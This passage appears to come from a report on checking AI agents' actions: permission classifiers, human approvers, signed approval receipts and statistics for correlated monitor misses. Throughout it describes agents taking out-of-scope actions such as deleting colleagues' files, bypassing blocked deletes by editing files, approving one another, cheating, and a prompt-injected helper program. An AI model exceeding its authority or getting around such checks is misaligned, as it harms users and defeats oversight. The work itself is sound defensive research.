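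Attacks on Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with neither sandbox nor reviewer. Turning both on cut that rate by about 70%. The remaining 30% is a rough guide to how often the added protections fail when the agent has already failed, although the test doesn't separate the reviewer's effect from the sandbox's. The attackers had tuned their attacks on an older Claude model, and OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published.

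### Requests that leave the limits unstated

Both companies' figures come from their own tests. An outside study, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), found far more misses when requests didn't specify exactly what the agent could touch. It tested auto mode on 128 such requests, from cancelling jobs to deleting old files, and auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond the user's authority. This was partly because 36.8% of all the changes were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. When an agent lacked the command to delete something, it often got the same result by editing a file. The classifier also missed 70.3% of the actions beyond the user's authority that it did review.

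Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between these figures and Anthropic's 17% to the different workload and do not see the results as contradictory. Anthropic had warned in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave the same 128 requests to newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and to a third agent, Qwen Code. Claude Code's checker missed 54% of out-of-scope actions, Codex's missed 93% and Qwen Code's missed 80%. Each checker judged its own agent's actions, so the figures can't be used to rank the products. None of the three checkers blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones.

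The checkers failed mostly because they lacked information. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files belonging to a range of tickets. The benchmark's answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention ownership. The agent deletes a colleague's files and the checker approves. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. Using a stronger model from the same vendor did not help Codex or Qwen Code. It seemed to help Claude Code, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage, and the product treats a refusal as a block.

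Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the limits, and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

| Checker | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

When the agents received the clearer requests, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The missing sentence had therefore caused the agents to propose the wrong action and the corroborators to approve it. This is another way for the two to fail together, and hiding the agent's prose does not prevent it. However, the added sentences were complete and correct because they came from the answer key, and users who have to write their own limits will forget some.

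Some misses remained for a different reason. In one run with the limits stated, Codex's reviewer rated 30 out-of-scope actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, and it approved 16 of them. Its explanations usually mentioned that the action was small or reversible. The reviewer had detected that consent was missing but approved the actions because the risk seemed modest, whereas Anthropic's classifier tends to detect the danger but wrongly infer consent.

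### People as approvers

People can also fail when they are shown adequate information. By August 2026, Claude Code users were approving 97% of permission requests. A careful reviewer would do the same if 97% of the requests were harmless, but the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work, which suggests that they do object when they have a reason to read closely. Anthropic calls the reflexive approval that Reid and colleagues describe *approval fatigue*, and OpenAI reports the same problem.

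Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 (89%). Testers refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

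Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. These counts are enough to fill in the whole table, including the joint misses:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In 110 cases (10.4%), both auto mode's classifier and the tester missed the command, slightly above the 9.5% expected if their misses were independent. The testers caught 13.6% of all commands but only 5% of those that auto mode allowed. Putting one of these testers behind the classifier would have reduced the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%.

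The study probably understates how well human reviewers do when the stakes are real. The testers worked in a practice environment on code that wasn't theirs, where mistakes had no consequences for them. They were also clicking through a stream of requests, unlike a finance manager who phones a supplier about one payment. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, and if there were only a few, both catch rates could depend heavily on which ones it chose. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show which approver raises more false alarms.

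Anthropic's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so differences in the users or their tasks could explain some of the gap.

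The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results. He imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a helper program before testing, which looks like routine setup but steals data. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could catch this, and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

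### Approvals that nobody verified

In a system with several agents, the corroborator may read a summary or a stored note instead of the original request. One agent might report that an action has been approved but add that nobody has confirmed the approval. If the next agent shortens the message and drops that caveat, the corroborator reads only that the action has been approved. A filter for malicious text won't catch this, because no agent has added anything false.

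Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, measured how much this omission matters. Hu wrote 40 risky actions, such as issuing a refund or giving a contractor access to data, that would be acceptable with confirmed authorisation but not without it. Eleven models judged each one with the same claim of authorisation, sometimes marked as unverified and sometimes with no marking. Removing the marking raised approval from 5% to 60% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 9% to 98% in Qwen2.5-14B. Four of the models show the range of responses:

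| Model | No claim | Claim marked unverified | Claim with no marking | Claim marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All four models treated an unmarked claim almost exactly like a verified one. The large jumps in approval have two parts, though. Compared with making no claim, marking a claim as unverified lowered Qwen2.5-14B's approval sharply, while leaving it unmarked raised approval by 22 points. Mistral-7B approved everything whenever there was a claim, marked or not.

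The marking also did not help the models tell good requests from bad. Llama approved 70% of harmless actions without the marking and 40% with it. Removing the marking made the models less cautious in general, about legitimate work as well as bad requests.

Ordinary software drops these markings without any attacker. When Hu asked five models to compress messages for an agent's memory, the compressed versions no longer marked claims as unverified in 36% to 90% of cases. In a complete chain of summariser, memory and corroborator, approval of risky actions rose from 0–5% to 57–81%. A better summariser preserved the wording 98% of the time, yet two corroborators still approved 43% and 48% of risky actions. The summary often stated the authorisation first and put the caveat in a separate sentence at the end, where it no longer clearly applied to the claim.

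Telling the corroborator to reject unverified claims removed the effect in two models, but made it larger in another and caused Llama to refuse many actions whose authorisation was verified. Hu recommends storing each claim's verification status in a separate attached data field that the corroborator reads directly, but has not built such a system. The open models had at most 14 billion parameters, and all eleven models tested are weaker than those that now check Claude Code and Codex, so the effect could be much smaller in current products.

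The same kind of loss can still occur in those products. Claude Code can delegate part of a task to a *subagent*, a second agent with its own context. The first agent's instruction then takes the place of the user's message, so anything the first agent invented looks like the user's wish. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the instruction before the subagent starts, while the user's real messages are still available for comparison. Messages can also be lost when Claude Code shortens a conversation that has grown too long. If a user said not to publish anything and the shortening removes that message, the classifier no longer receives that instruction. For a guarantee, Anthropic advises writing a fixed rule that denies the action.

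### The action, the user's words and fetched evidence

A corroborator needs to see the exact action, because a summary can leave out the harmful part. For a payment, it needs the payee, amount and account number that the bank will receive, and the approval must apply only to those values. For code, it needs to see what the command will run. If an agent writes a script and then runs it, Anthropic's classifier judges the contents of the script. This approach doesn't cover cases like Willison's helper program, where the harmful code comes from outside and never appears in the transcript.

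The corroborator also needs to see the user's exact words, including any limits. An agent's report that the user agreed is an unverified claim, and Hu's results show how easily a model accepts such claims. When the user's words don't make clear what the agent may touch, Yang and colleagues suggest asking the user or relying on a written policy.

Evidence about the target of the action is the hardest part to supply safely. Yang and colleagues tested its value by giving the same actions to nine models in a common procedure, adding information step by step:

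| Average miss rate | Request and tool calls | Plus tool results | Plus current facts about the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original request | 58% | 62% | 59% |
| Limits stated | 9% | 2% | 1% |

A checker can't make use of knowing who owns a file unless it also knows that ownership matters. Once the request stated the limits, the extra facts from tool results removed most of the remaining misses. The effect was greatest for commands that cancelled a job by its number, because a checker can't tell from the number alone whose job it is. Models given the limits missed 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations when they couldn't see tool results and 4% when they could.

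Those tool results contained no injected instructions. In an attack, tool results could carry the attacker's text to the checker, which is why Anthropic closed that channel. A corroborator, or the harness on its behalf, can instead fetch specific facts from a source that the originator doesn't control. Claude Code's harness now does some of this. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, it checks whether there is any and tells the classifier. It also checks whether an upload's destination is public or private.

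Anthropic added facts of this kind after Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic attributes the improvement mainly to the added context, though it also introduced new rules about sharing data.

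A checker that could look things up also did better in an earlier test of code review. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) compared a GPT-5 reviewer that saw only the proposed change with one that could search the whole codebase and run programs. The reviewer with this access found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms.

More evidence doesn't help if the checker fails to use it. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, tested an LLM judge on 27 safety violations that fixed checks had identified. The judge missed 12 when it read only the transcript. When it also had the complete server logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two more false alarms. A short answer to a specific question may be easier to use than a complete log. For the $40,000 invoice, the useful question is whether the account number matches the one in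 the company's own supplier record. The harness can look that up without showing the judge the email.

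## Who may approve, and how approval is tied to one action

A judge offers no protection if the agent can get around its verdict, even if the judge works in a fresh session, reads the user's exact words and compares the account number with the supplier record. Suppose the invoice company's harness pays as soon as anyone posts "approved" in a chat channel where the agent can post, or accepts last week's approval for this week's payment. In either case, the payment can run even if the judge rejects it.

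In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill set two conditions for an approval to protect anything. Taking over the agent must not be enough to obtain the approval, and the approval must be tied to the exact action that runs. Common designs fail one or the other. If an agent asks its user to reply "yes" in its own chat, anyone who can post in that chat can approve. If an approval names a tool or a session but not the payment, the agent can use it for a different payment.

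### Keeping approval out of the agent's reach

The idea of keeping approval out of reach comes from ordinary logins. A password and a code from a phone count as two factors because a thief who steals one still lacks the other. If the user types both into the same phishing page, the thief gets both, and the second factor adds no protection. Asking an agent to check twice can fail in the same way. Kodathala and colleagues cite a case from the red-team study *Agents of Chaos* in which an agent asked for confirmation twice before a destructive reset. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who was not the agent's owner.

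*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) offers a way to tell whether two parties are separate. It treats everything under the same administration, keys or update process as one *trust domain*, then identifies which domains, alone or together, can cause the action. A second component adds no separation if one domain can change its rule, supply all its inputs, switch it off or bypass it. In the invoice company, a payment could go through without the finance manager's approval if the agent's login can edit the approved-supplier list, raise the limit above which payments need confirmation, or reach the bank directly.

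The analysis should also cover recovery and maintenance procedures. When Wu and colleagues modelled their own company's protocol, the ordinary route to execution required five trust domains, but a route that included replacing a certificate required only three.

One way to keep approval away from the agent is to require a *passkey*, a private key that stays on the approver's device and signs only after a fingerprint or PIN. Kodathala and colleagues built an approval gateway on a separate host that asks for a passkey signature from the user's phone. In their experiments, the phone had no measurable advantage over a trusted confirmation screen on the agent's own machine, apart from differences that came from another feature. However, no experiment let the attacker take over that machine's display, which is the situation a separate phone is meant for. The argument for the phone therefore rests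 on the threat model and on an outsider's ability to verify the signature later.

The gateway registers a person's first passkey only with a one-time token, sent to that person through a channel the agent can't use. Otherwise, an agent could enrol a key in the manager's name and approve its own payments.

### Linking approval to amount and payee

European payment law already ties approvals to transactions. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires *dynamic linking* for remote electronic payments. Under Article 5, the payment provider must make the payer aware of the amount and payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and the provider must accept it only for the original amount and payee. The European Banking Authority's page *Dynamic linking for batch transactions* notes that the code for a batch of payments must be specific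 to the total amount and the specified payees.

Tying approval to only the amount and payee may not be enough for an agent's actions. A code tied only to $40,000 and the supplier's name would fit the fraudulent payment as well as the genuine one, because only the account differs. Kodathala and colleagues therefore bind the approval to every argument of the tool call and show all of them to the approver. In one simulation, 20% of attacks succeeded when the approver saw only the payee and amount, compared with 6% when the approver saw every argument. The team assumed the rates at which the simulated approver overlooked details, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

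### A signed approval, step by step

Schrock (2026), in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, proposes a detailed format for such approvals. Applied to the invoice, it would work roughly like this:

1. The approval software records every detail of the payment, including the payee, amount, account and the agent that proposed it. It then puts the record into a *canonical form*, with a fixed order and notation, so that any program handling the same record gets the same bytes.
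2. The software computes a *hash* of those bytes, a 256-bit fingerprint. Changing one digit of the account number changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two payments with the same hash.
3. It creates a second record containing the hash, the approver's identifier, the exact version of the company's policy and the payment system that will check the approval. This record also has an expiry time (15 minutes later in Schrock's example) and a *nonce*, a random number for one use only.
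4. The manager's phone displays the payment from the record that produced the hash, and not from the agent's description.
5. If she agrees, she unlocks her key with a fingerprint or PIN, and the phone signs a hash of the second record. Neither the agent nor the operator of the approval software has the key. If she refuses, the phone signs the refusal.
6. Before paying, the payment system recomputes the hashes, checks the signature against the manager's registered public key and confirms that the approval has not expired. It also checks that the proposer and the approver are different parties. It marks the approval as used in a single step that two simultaneous requests cannot both complete.

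In symbols, with H for the hash function:

h = H(payment)

c = H(h, approver, policy, payment system, expiry, nonce)

s = Sign(manager's private key, c)

If anyone changes the account after the manager signs, h changes, so c changes too, and her signature s is no longer valid. When the policy requires two approvers, each signs a separate record with its own nonce. Both records contain the same random number, which prevents anyone from combining signatures collected in different attempts.

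Kodathala and colleagues' gateway follows much the same sequence, but it executes its own stored copy of the action. If the agent resends the arguments and they differ, the gateway refuses. In scripted tests, a compromised agent tried to change an action after approval or to reuse an old approval. Both attacks succeeded every time when the approval covered only a session, and never when it was bound to the action. This protection doesn't depend on how attentive the approver is.

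Step 4 does depend on what the approver is shown. The team tested 15 language models as approvers. The models refused 30% of attacks when shown the agent's description and 98% when shown a display built from the action itself. With that display, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text.

When an agent operates a web browser, the page can change between approval and click. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads the recipient and amount from the form the browser is about to submit, displays them outside the web page, and checks the action again at submission. On the paper's 24-scenario benchmark, the system reduced the attack success rate from 68–100%, depending on the model, to zero, and agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks. A program simulated the person confirming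 the actions.

Many developers get much weaker approvals by default. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes, the software that developers use to run agents, but excluded proprietary products such as Claude Code and Codex. They could measure how approval was tied to an action in eight approval mechanisms. Three ensured that the approved action was the one that ran, one did so partially, and four allowed the action to change after approval. In five mechanisms, the same approval worked twice if the run was restored to an earlier state. Developers can add the missing checks themselves.

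### Authorization receipts as a proposed standard

After the payment, the approval software creates a *receipt* containing the action, the signed records and the note that the approval has been used. An auditor with the right public keys can check the receipt without contacting the company. An ordinary approval log is harder to check this way because the company's own administrators may be able to edit it.

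Schrock alone proposed the format, and Schrock's company, EMILIA Protocol, develops it. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Version 12 is dated 16 August 2026 and expires on 17 February 2027 unless a newer version replaces it. The draft is intended for the standards track, but earlier in August the IETF's tracker listed it as an individual submission with no publication stream, so it is not an IETF standard.

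Schrock describes a receipt as evidence, not authorization. The payment system still has to apply its current policy, and an old receipt cannot justify a new payment. Approval protects most when the check runs in the system that moves the money, because an attacker would have to control that system to avoid the check. A gate between the agent and that system protects against prompt injection and agent error, but anyone who controls the gate's code can bypass it. Some deployments would only produce receipts for auditors, without blocking any actions.

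The draft requires implementations to state which of these arrangements they use, though Schrock's reference implementation doesn't yet do so. Under the draft, each organisation should also keep control of its own list of approvers. If the supplier of the approval software controlled the list, the supplier could add its own key under the manager's name.

### Separation of duties among agents

Schrock's draft forbids an initiator from approving its own action, but agents can comply in name only. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) quotes an industry analysis, according to which a human cannot approve their own request but agents can, "by routing through each other". Under Wu and colleagues' test, two agents' approvals would count as one if one agent can instruct the other to approve, or if the same operator can reconfigure both.

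Jing built and tested a system with four roles. A *planner* drafts actions, a *policy gate* decides which to admit, an *executor* runs the admitted actions, and an *auditor* later reviews the record. The gate is a rule layer, so the agent's arguments don't change how it treats an action. The agent cannot write to the gate, its policy or the record.

The benchmark has 313 cases. The main results come from 117 attempts to express a forbidden action in a form that the rules might not recognise:

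| Configuration | Attempts that got through |
|---|---|
| No gate | 98.3% |
| Gate that matches command text | 43.6% |
| Full architecture | 30.8% |
| Full architecture with a sandbox | 7.7% |

Dividing the work among the roles therefore left almost a third of the attempts unblocked, and the operating-system sandbox produced the last large reduction. With the sandbox, the system also blocked 6 of 54 harmless tasks (11.1%). The gate itself raised no false alarms. The tasks were blocked because the gate and the sandbox allowed different folders.

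The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran the relevant attempts against the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that could be scored (7.6%) took effect. But none of these was among the five that the simulation had predicted, so the close match between the rates supports the simulation less than it seems to.

All these figures count a request for human approval as granted, as if the agent had answered it. That is a suitable worst case for agents that can approve one another. Jing also instructed three models to seek approval before doing anything dangerous. With requests again counted as granted, the models let through between 90% and 100% of a smaller sample of the attempts, including some where the model did ask. The samples differ, but the gap is large enough to favour enforcing approval outside the model.

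Jing's tests also show that a system can easily tie an approval to the wrong thing. An early version checked whether an action's description had changed since approval, but not whether the file to be run had changed. In an end-to-end test, two of seven altered files ran and deleted a decoy. After Jing tied approval to the file's exact bytes, none of the seven ran. A later version let agents reuse approvals until Jing made them single-use. The benchmark exposed both defects, which design review had missed.

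Jing leaves collusion between agents out of scope, so the experiments don't measure how often one agent could obtain a harmful approval through another.

### Evidence with a common root

Pieces of evidence can also look separate while depending on the same party. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* counts the *control domains* behind a fact, meaning the parties whose compromise could falsify the evidence for it. If Dᵢ is the set of domains that could each falsify the i-th piece of evidence, the number of independent sources is

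m = the size of the smallest set of domains that includes at least one member of every Dᵢ

For example, before an agent installs a package from npm, the main registry for JavaScript, it may check which source-code repository the package came from. The registry and a signed build record each name a repository, and the repository may itself declare the package. Two of these three sources depend on GitHub, because its build service produced every build record in the study and it also stores the repository's declaration. Compromising one repository could therefore forge both. The smallest set is the registry plus GitHub, so m = 2.

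Before this correction, 16% of 450 npm packages and 32% of 300 packages from PyPI, the Python registry, appeared to have three independent witnesses, but none did afterward.

If an attacker corrupts one of two independent sources, the two disagree and the certifier refuses to act, though it can't tell which is right. With three sources, the two uncorrupted ones outvote the corrupted one. In general, if an attacker may control up to k domains, the certifier needs more than 2k independent sources to be sure of recovering the right value.

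Such corroboration is often missing. The study counted how many separate authorities had listed each of 70,966 people, companies and other entities on sanctions lists. About 25% had been listed by two or more authorities, and about 15% by three or more. Treating every published list as independent would have raised these figures to 37.5% and 22.7%. Even the lower figures are upper bounds on independent corroboration, because one authority may list an entity only because another has.

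The supplier is often the only source for its own bank account details. The paper proves that when an attacker might control the only source of a value, no rule can safely accept that value without checking it against something trusted. For payments, the paper's certifier requires the account to match the payee's name at the bank and to appear on a list made when the company took on the supplier. The protection then depends on who is allowed to edit that list.

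Even when the sources are independent, a single model may read all of them, and a systematic misreading could produce the same wrong value from several untampered documents. The study tested six set-ups, five in which a single model read every source and one in which each source had a different model. In each set-up, the models read untampered documents 654 times, and no two readings of the same payment agreed on a wrong value. From this the paper estimates that such agreement occurs in fewer than 2% of cases, though only for its own synthetic invoices.

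### Valid approvals of harmful actions

Suppose the invoice company's manager has her key on her phone, the display shows the real account number, and the bank checks her signature before paying. If the fraudster has convinced her that the supplier changed banks, she will sign and every check will pass. Schrock states that a signature doesn't prove understanding, and that requiring several approvers doesn't prevent them from colluding. The receipt does record whose key approved the payment, which helps an investigator.

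Approval fatigue remains a problem. In Kodathala and colleagues' simulations, a flood of requests eventually won approval every time when there were no limits, and between 45% and 60% of the time when there were. In the draft, Schrock advises organisations to reserve signed approval for rare, high-risk actions, watch for approvers who sign almost instantly or never refuse, and run agreed drills in which the display doesn't match the request.

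An LLM judge with its own credentials can meet both of Kodathala and colleagues' conditions and still run on the same model as the agent. Most of the attacks that the 15 models caught so well left a visible mismatch between the action and the user's task, such as an extra recipient on an email. If the user believes the forged invoice and asks the agent to pay the new account, the judge has no such mismatch to find.

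## Statistics for failing together

The quantity to measure is the corroborator's miss rate on the originator's own bad proposals, which is the conditional term in the multiplication argument. This rate can differ a lot from the corroborator's miss rate on harmful actions that somebody else wrote.

The same problem arises in ordinary software when a checker looks for errors in the output of a *primary* program. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, define the checker's *coverage* as the probability that it flags a failure, given that the primary has failed. The miss rate is one minus the coverage. They conclude that coverage cannot be defined without assuming a particular primary or a population of them, because the primary's errors determine what the checker has to judge. A statement that a judge misses 10% of harmful actions is therefore incomplete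 unless it specifies which agent or agents took them.

The miss rate can also rise when the primary improves. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, trained a neural network to drive a simulated car and saved it at several stages of training. They recorded its crashes at each stage, then replayed them with a separate emergency-braking monitor switched on and counted how many it prevented. Further training could make the driving network safer but the monitor less effective, and could even make the car as a whole less safe. This can happen if most of the remaining hazards are ones the monitor handles badly. A company that updates its agent should therefore measure the corroborator's miss rate again, even if the corroborator hasn't changed.

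### Testing the corroborator on the originator's own mistakes

The direct way to measure this miss rate is to run the originator on many tasks, collect the harmful actions it proposes, and count how many the corroborator approves. The permission-checking figures from Yang, Zhou and colleagues are of this kind, because each product's checker judged actions its own agent had taken.

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a more elaborate version of this test. Six small open models answered questions about medical images, and the team kept the answers that disagreed with the reference answers. Each model then judged the wrong answers from all six in a fresh context, without knowing which model had written them. This let the team measure a model's extra leniency towards its own errors, after adjusting for how lenient each model was in general and how hard each model's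 errors were to spot.

They expressed this leniency as an *odds ratio*, which compares the odds in two situations. The odds of accepting an answer are the probability of accepting it divided by the probability of rejecting it. After the adjustments, each model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high when the answer was its own. A model that accepts half of the other models' errors would accept 70% of its own at the low end of that range and 90% at the high end.

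When Jin and colleagues had the models answer again without seeing the original wrong answer, 79% of the new answers repeated the error or were compatible with it. The exact figures may not carry over from medical images to agent actions, but they show that a corroborator can make the originator's mistake without seeing the originator's conclusion.

The miss rate also depends on how capable the originator is. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked individual steps in solutions to difficult mathematics problems. All three caught errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them, more easily than errors by the other two. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst on its own errors. Testing a judge on mistakes from a weaker model is therefore likely to overstate how well it will check a stronger one.

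This test is difficult mainly because good agents rarely propose harmful actions. Trajectory Labs' attacks on Claude agents, for example, succeeded far too rarely for anyone to estimate a miss rate. An evaluator can plant faults to produce more failures, but Popov and Strigini warn that the chance of catching a planted fault may be unrelated to the chance of catching a real one.

This test also cannot show whether the two parties' misses are correlated, because the originator failed on every case. Measuring correlation would also require cases that the originator handled correctly.

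### Testing both on a fixed set of actions

The alternative is to write a fixed set of actions, label each one harmful or harmless, and have both models judge all of them. The set can contain hundreds of harmful actions, and every pair of checkers judges the same ones. It also includes harmful actions that only one model catches and ones that both catch, and both kinds are needed to calculate a correlation.

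But a fixed corpus only tests whether the originator recognises a harmful action when asked, and an agent may propose an action that it would reject as a judge. Vaid's reviewer, for example, rejected almost every cheat, although agents running on the same model often cheated. If the judges see only the action, the test also leaves out the forged email and anything else in the shared context that could mislead both the agent and the checker.

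The mix of cases also affects how often the judge misses the agent's errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent handles 9,000 payments to known accounts and gets 90 wrong, and handles 1,000 payments to changed accounts and gets 100 wrong. If the judge misses 10% of the errors on known accounts and 60% of those on changed accounts, it misses 69 of 190 errors, or 36%. Weighting the two miss rates by the number of payments would give 15%, because only a tenth of the payments, but more than half of the errors, involve changed accounts.

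Popov and Strigini show that the gap between these two calculations depends on covariance, meaning whether the checker tends to be weak on the same cases as the primary. Testing each separately cannot reveal this. A corpus whose author chose the proportions of each kind of action has the same limitation. Such a corpus is most useful for comparing possible corroborators, but the originator's own mistakes are a better test of the chosen pair.

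### Two judges that each miss 59 actions

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested several LLM judges and a rule layer on a fixed corpus of 560 harmful actions. The next calculations use its counts, which treat a request for human review as a catch. Two of the judges, here called A and B, missed 59 actions each, including 29 that both missed.

| | B missed | B caught | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
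| A missed | 29 | 30 | 59 |
| A caught | 30 | 471 | 501 |
| Total | 59 | 501 | 560 |

Each judge missed 59 of the 560 actions, or 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would miss 0.105 × 0.105 = 1.1% of the actions, or about 6. Both judges missed the same 29 actions, or 5.2%, which is nearly five times the rate expected under independence.

The conditional miss rate is closest to what an operator needs to know. B missed 29 of the 59 actions that A missed (49%), but only 30 of the 501 that A caught (6%). If A stands in for the originator and B is the corroborator, B stops only about half of the harmful actions that reach it, although it catches nearly 90% of the whole set.

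*Phi* summarises the table in one number. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient, calculated on two records in which 1 marks a miss and 0 marks a catch. Let *a* be the number of actions that both judges missed, *b* and *c* the numbers that only A and only B missed, and *d* the number that both caught:

phi = (ad − bc) ÷ √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

phi = (29 × 471 − 30 × 30) ÷ (59 × 501) = 0.43

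Independent misses give a phi of 0. Complete overlap gives 1 if the two miss rates are equal, and a negative value means that each judge tends to catch what the other misses. Phi also accounts exactly for the gap between the independence product and the observed joint miss rate. With p and q as the two miss rates,

P(both miss) = pq + phi × √[p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)]

Here the correlation adds 4.1 percentage points to the 1.1% predicted by multiplication, which gives the observed 5.2%.

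Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) point out in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* that positive correlation between failures makes a pipeline more reliable if every stage has to succeed, because the failures are concentrated in fewer tasks. With the same correlation, a redundant arrangement, where one success is enough, becomes less reliable because all its components are more likely to fail on the same task. A corroborator is meant to provide redundancy, so multiplying miss rates overstates the protection when the correlation is positive.

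The odds ratio for the table is ad ÷ bc = (29 × 471) ÷ (30 × 30), or about 15. B's odds of missing an action are therefore about 15 times as high if A missed it, while B's miss rate is about eight times as high (49% rather than 6%). If A and B missed actions independently, the odds ratio would be 1. *Yule's Q* rescales the odds ratio to run from −1 to 1, using the formula (OR − 1) ÷ (OR + 1), and is 0.88 here.

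Yang also defines *multiplication-equivalent layers*, the number of independent checkers that would produce the observed joint miss rate. To calculate it, take the geometric mean of the miss rates, which for two checkers is the square root of their product, and find the power of that mean that equals the joint rate:

layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(geometric mean of the miss rates)

layers = ln(0.0518) ÷ ln(0.1054) = 1.32

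Two independent judges would score 2. These two give about as much protection as 1.32 independent judges with the same miss rate, so the second judge adds roughly a third of what an independent one would. If a pair has no joint misses, the formula has no finite value, and the data give only a lower limit. This measure differs from the effective number of votes, which measures how much information a panel's averaged verdicts carry.

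All these statistics use harmful actions only. Including harmless ones would mix misses with false alarms, which combine differently. If either of two judges can block an action, and each blocks 2% of harmless actions, independent judges would together block almost 4%, while judges with identical false alarms would block 2%. Correlation therefore reduces false alarms but increases joint misses, and overall accuracy does not show this difference. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), which tested 37 models, found that checking by the same model or model family helps little, and attributes this to how often such checkers accept wrong answers.

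### A rule layer and one of the judges

Now replace one of the judges with the rule layer. It misses 75 of the 560 actions, so on its own it is worse than the judge it replaces. But only 7 of those 75 are among the remaining judge's 59 misses:

| | Judge missed | Judge caught | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer missed | 7 | 68 | 75 |
| Rule layer caught | 52 | 433 | 485 |
| Total | 59 | 501 | 560 |

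The same formulas give very different results for the two pairs:

| Statistic | Two judges | Rule layer and judge | Value under independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint misses predicted by multiplication | 6.2 | 7.9 | – |
| Joint misses observed | 29 (5.2%) | 7 (1.3%) | Same as predicted |
| Replacement's miss rate on the remaining judge's misses | 49% | 12% | Its ordinary miss rate |
| Phi | 0.43 | −0.02 | 0 |
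| Odds ratio | 15.2 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Multiplication-equivalent layers | 1.32 | 2.06 | 2 |

The rule layer misses 12% of the actions that the judge missed, slightly less than its ordinary 13%. Replacing the other judge with the rule layer therefore cut the joint misses from 29 to 7, even though the rule layer has a higher miss rate on its own. A buyer who compared only the separate miss rates would have chosen the other judge.

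The pair had seven joint misses, and we would expect about eight if their misses were independent. Chance could easily produce that difference, so the figure of 2.06 does not mean that the pair is better than independent. With so few joint misses, the confidence limits are wide.

### When the two miss rates differ

Phi can reach 1 only if both checkers miss equally often. The rule layer misses 75 actions and the judge misses 59, so they can have at most 59 misses in common. Even then, the rule layer would have 16 misses to itself. If p is the smaller miss rate and q the larger, the highest possible value is

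largest phi = √[p(1 − q) ÷ (q(1 − p))]

This is 0.87 for the rule layer and the judge, close enough to 1 to make little difference. It can be much lower when the miss rates are far apart.

Multiplication-equivalent layers have a corresponding *floor*. The joint miss rate can't exceed the smaller of the two miss rates, and it equals that rate when the more accurate checker's misses are all shared. The lowest possible number of layers is therefore

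floor = ln(smaller miss rate) ÷ ln(geometric mean of the miss rates)

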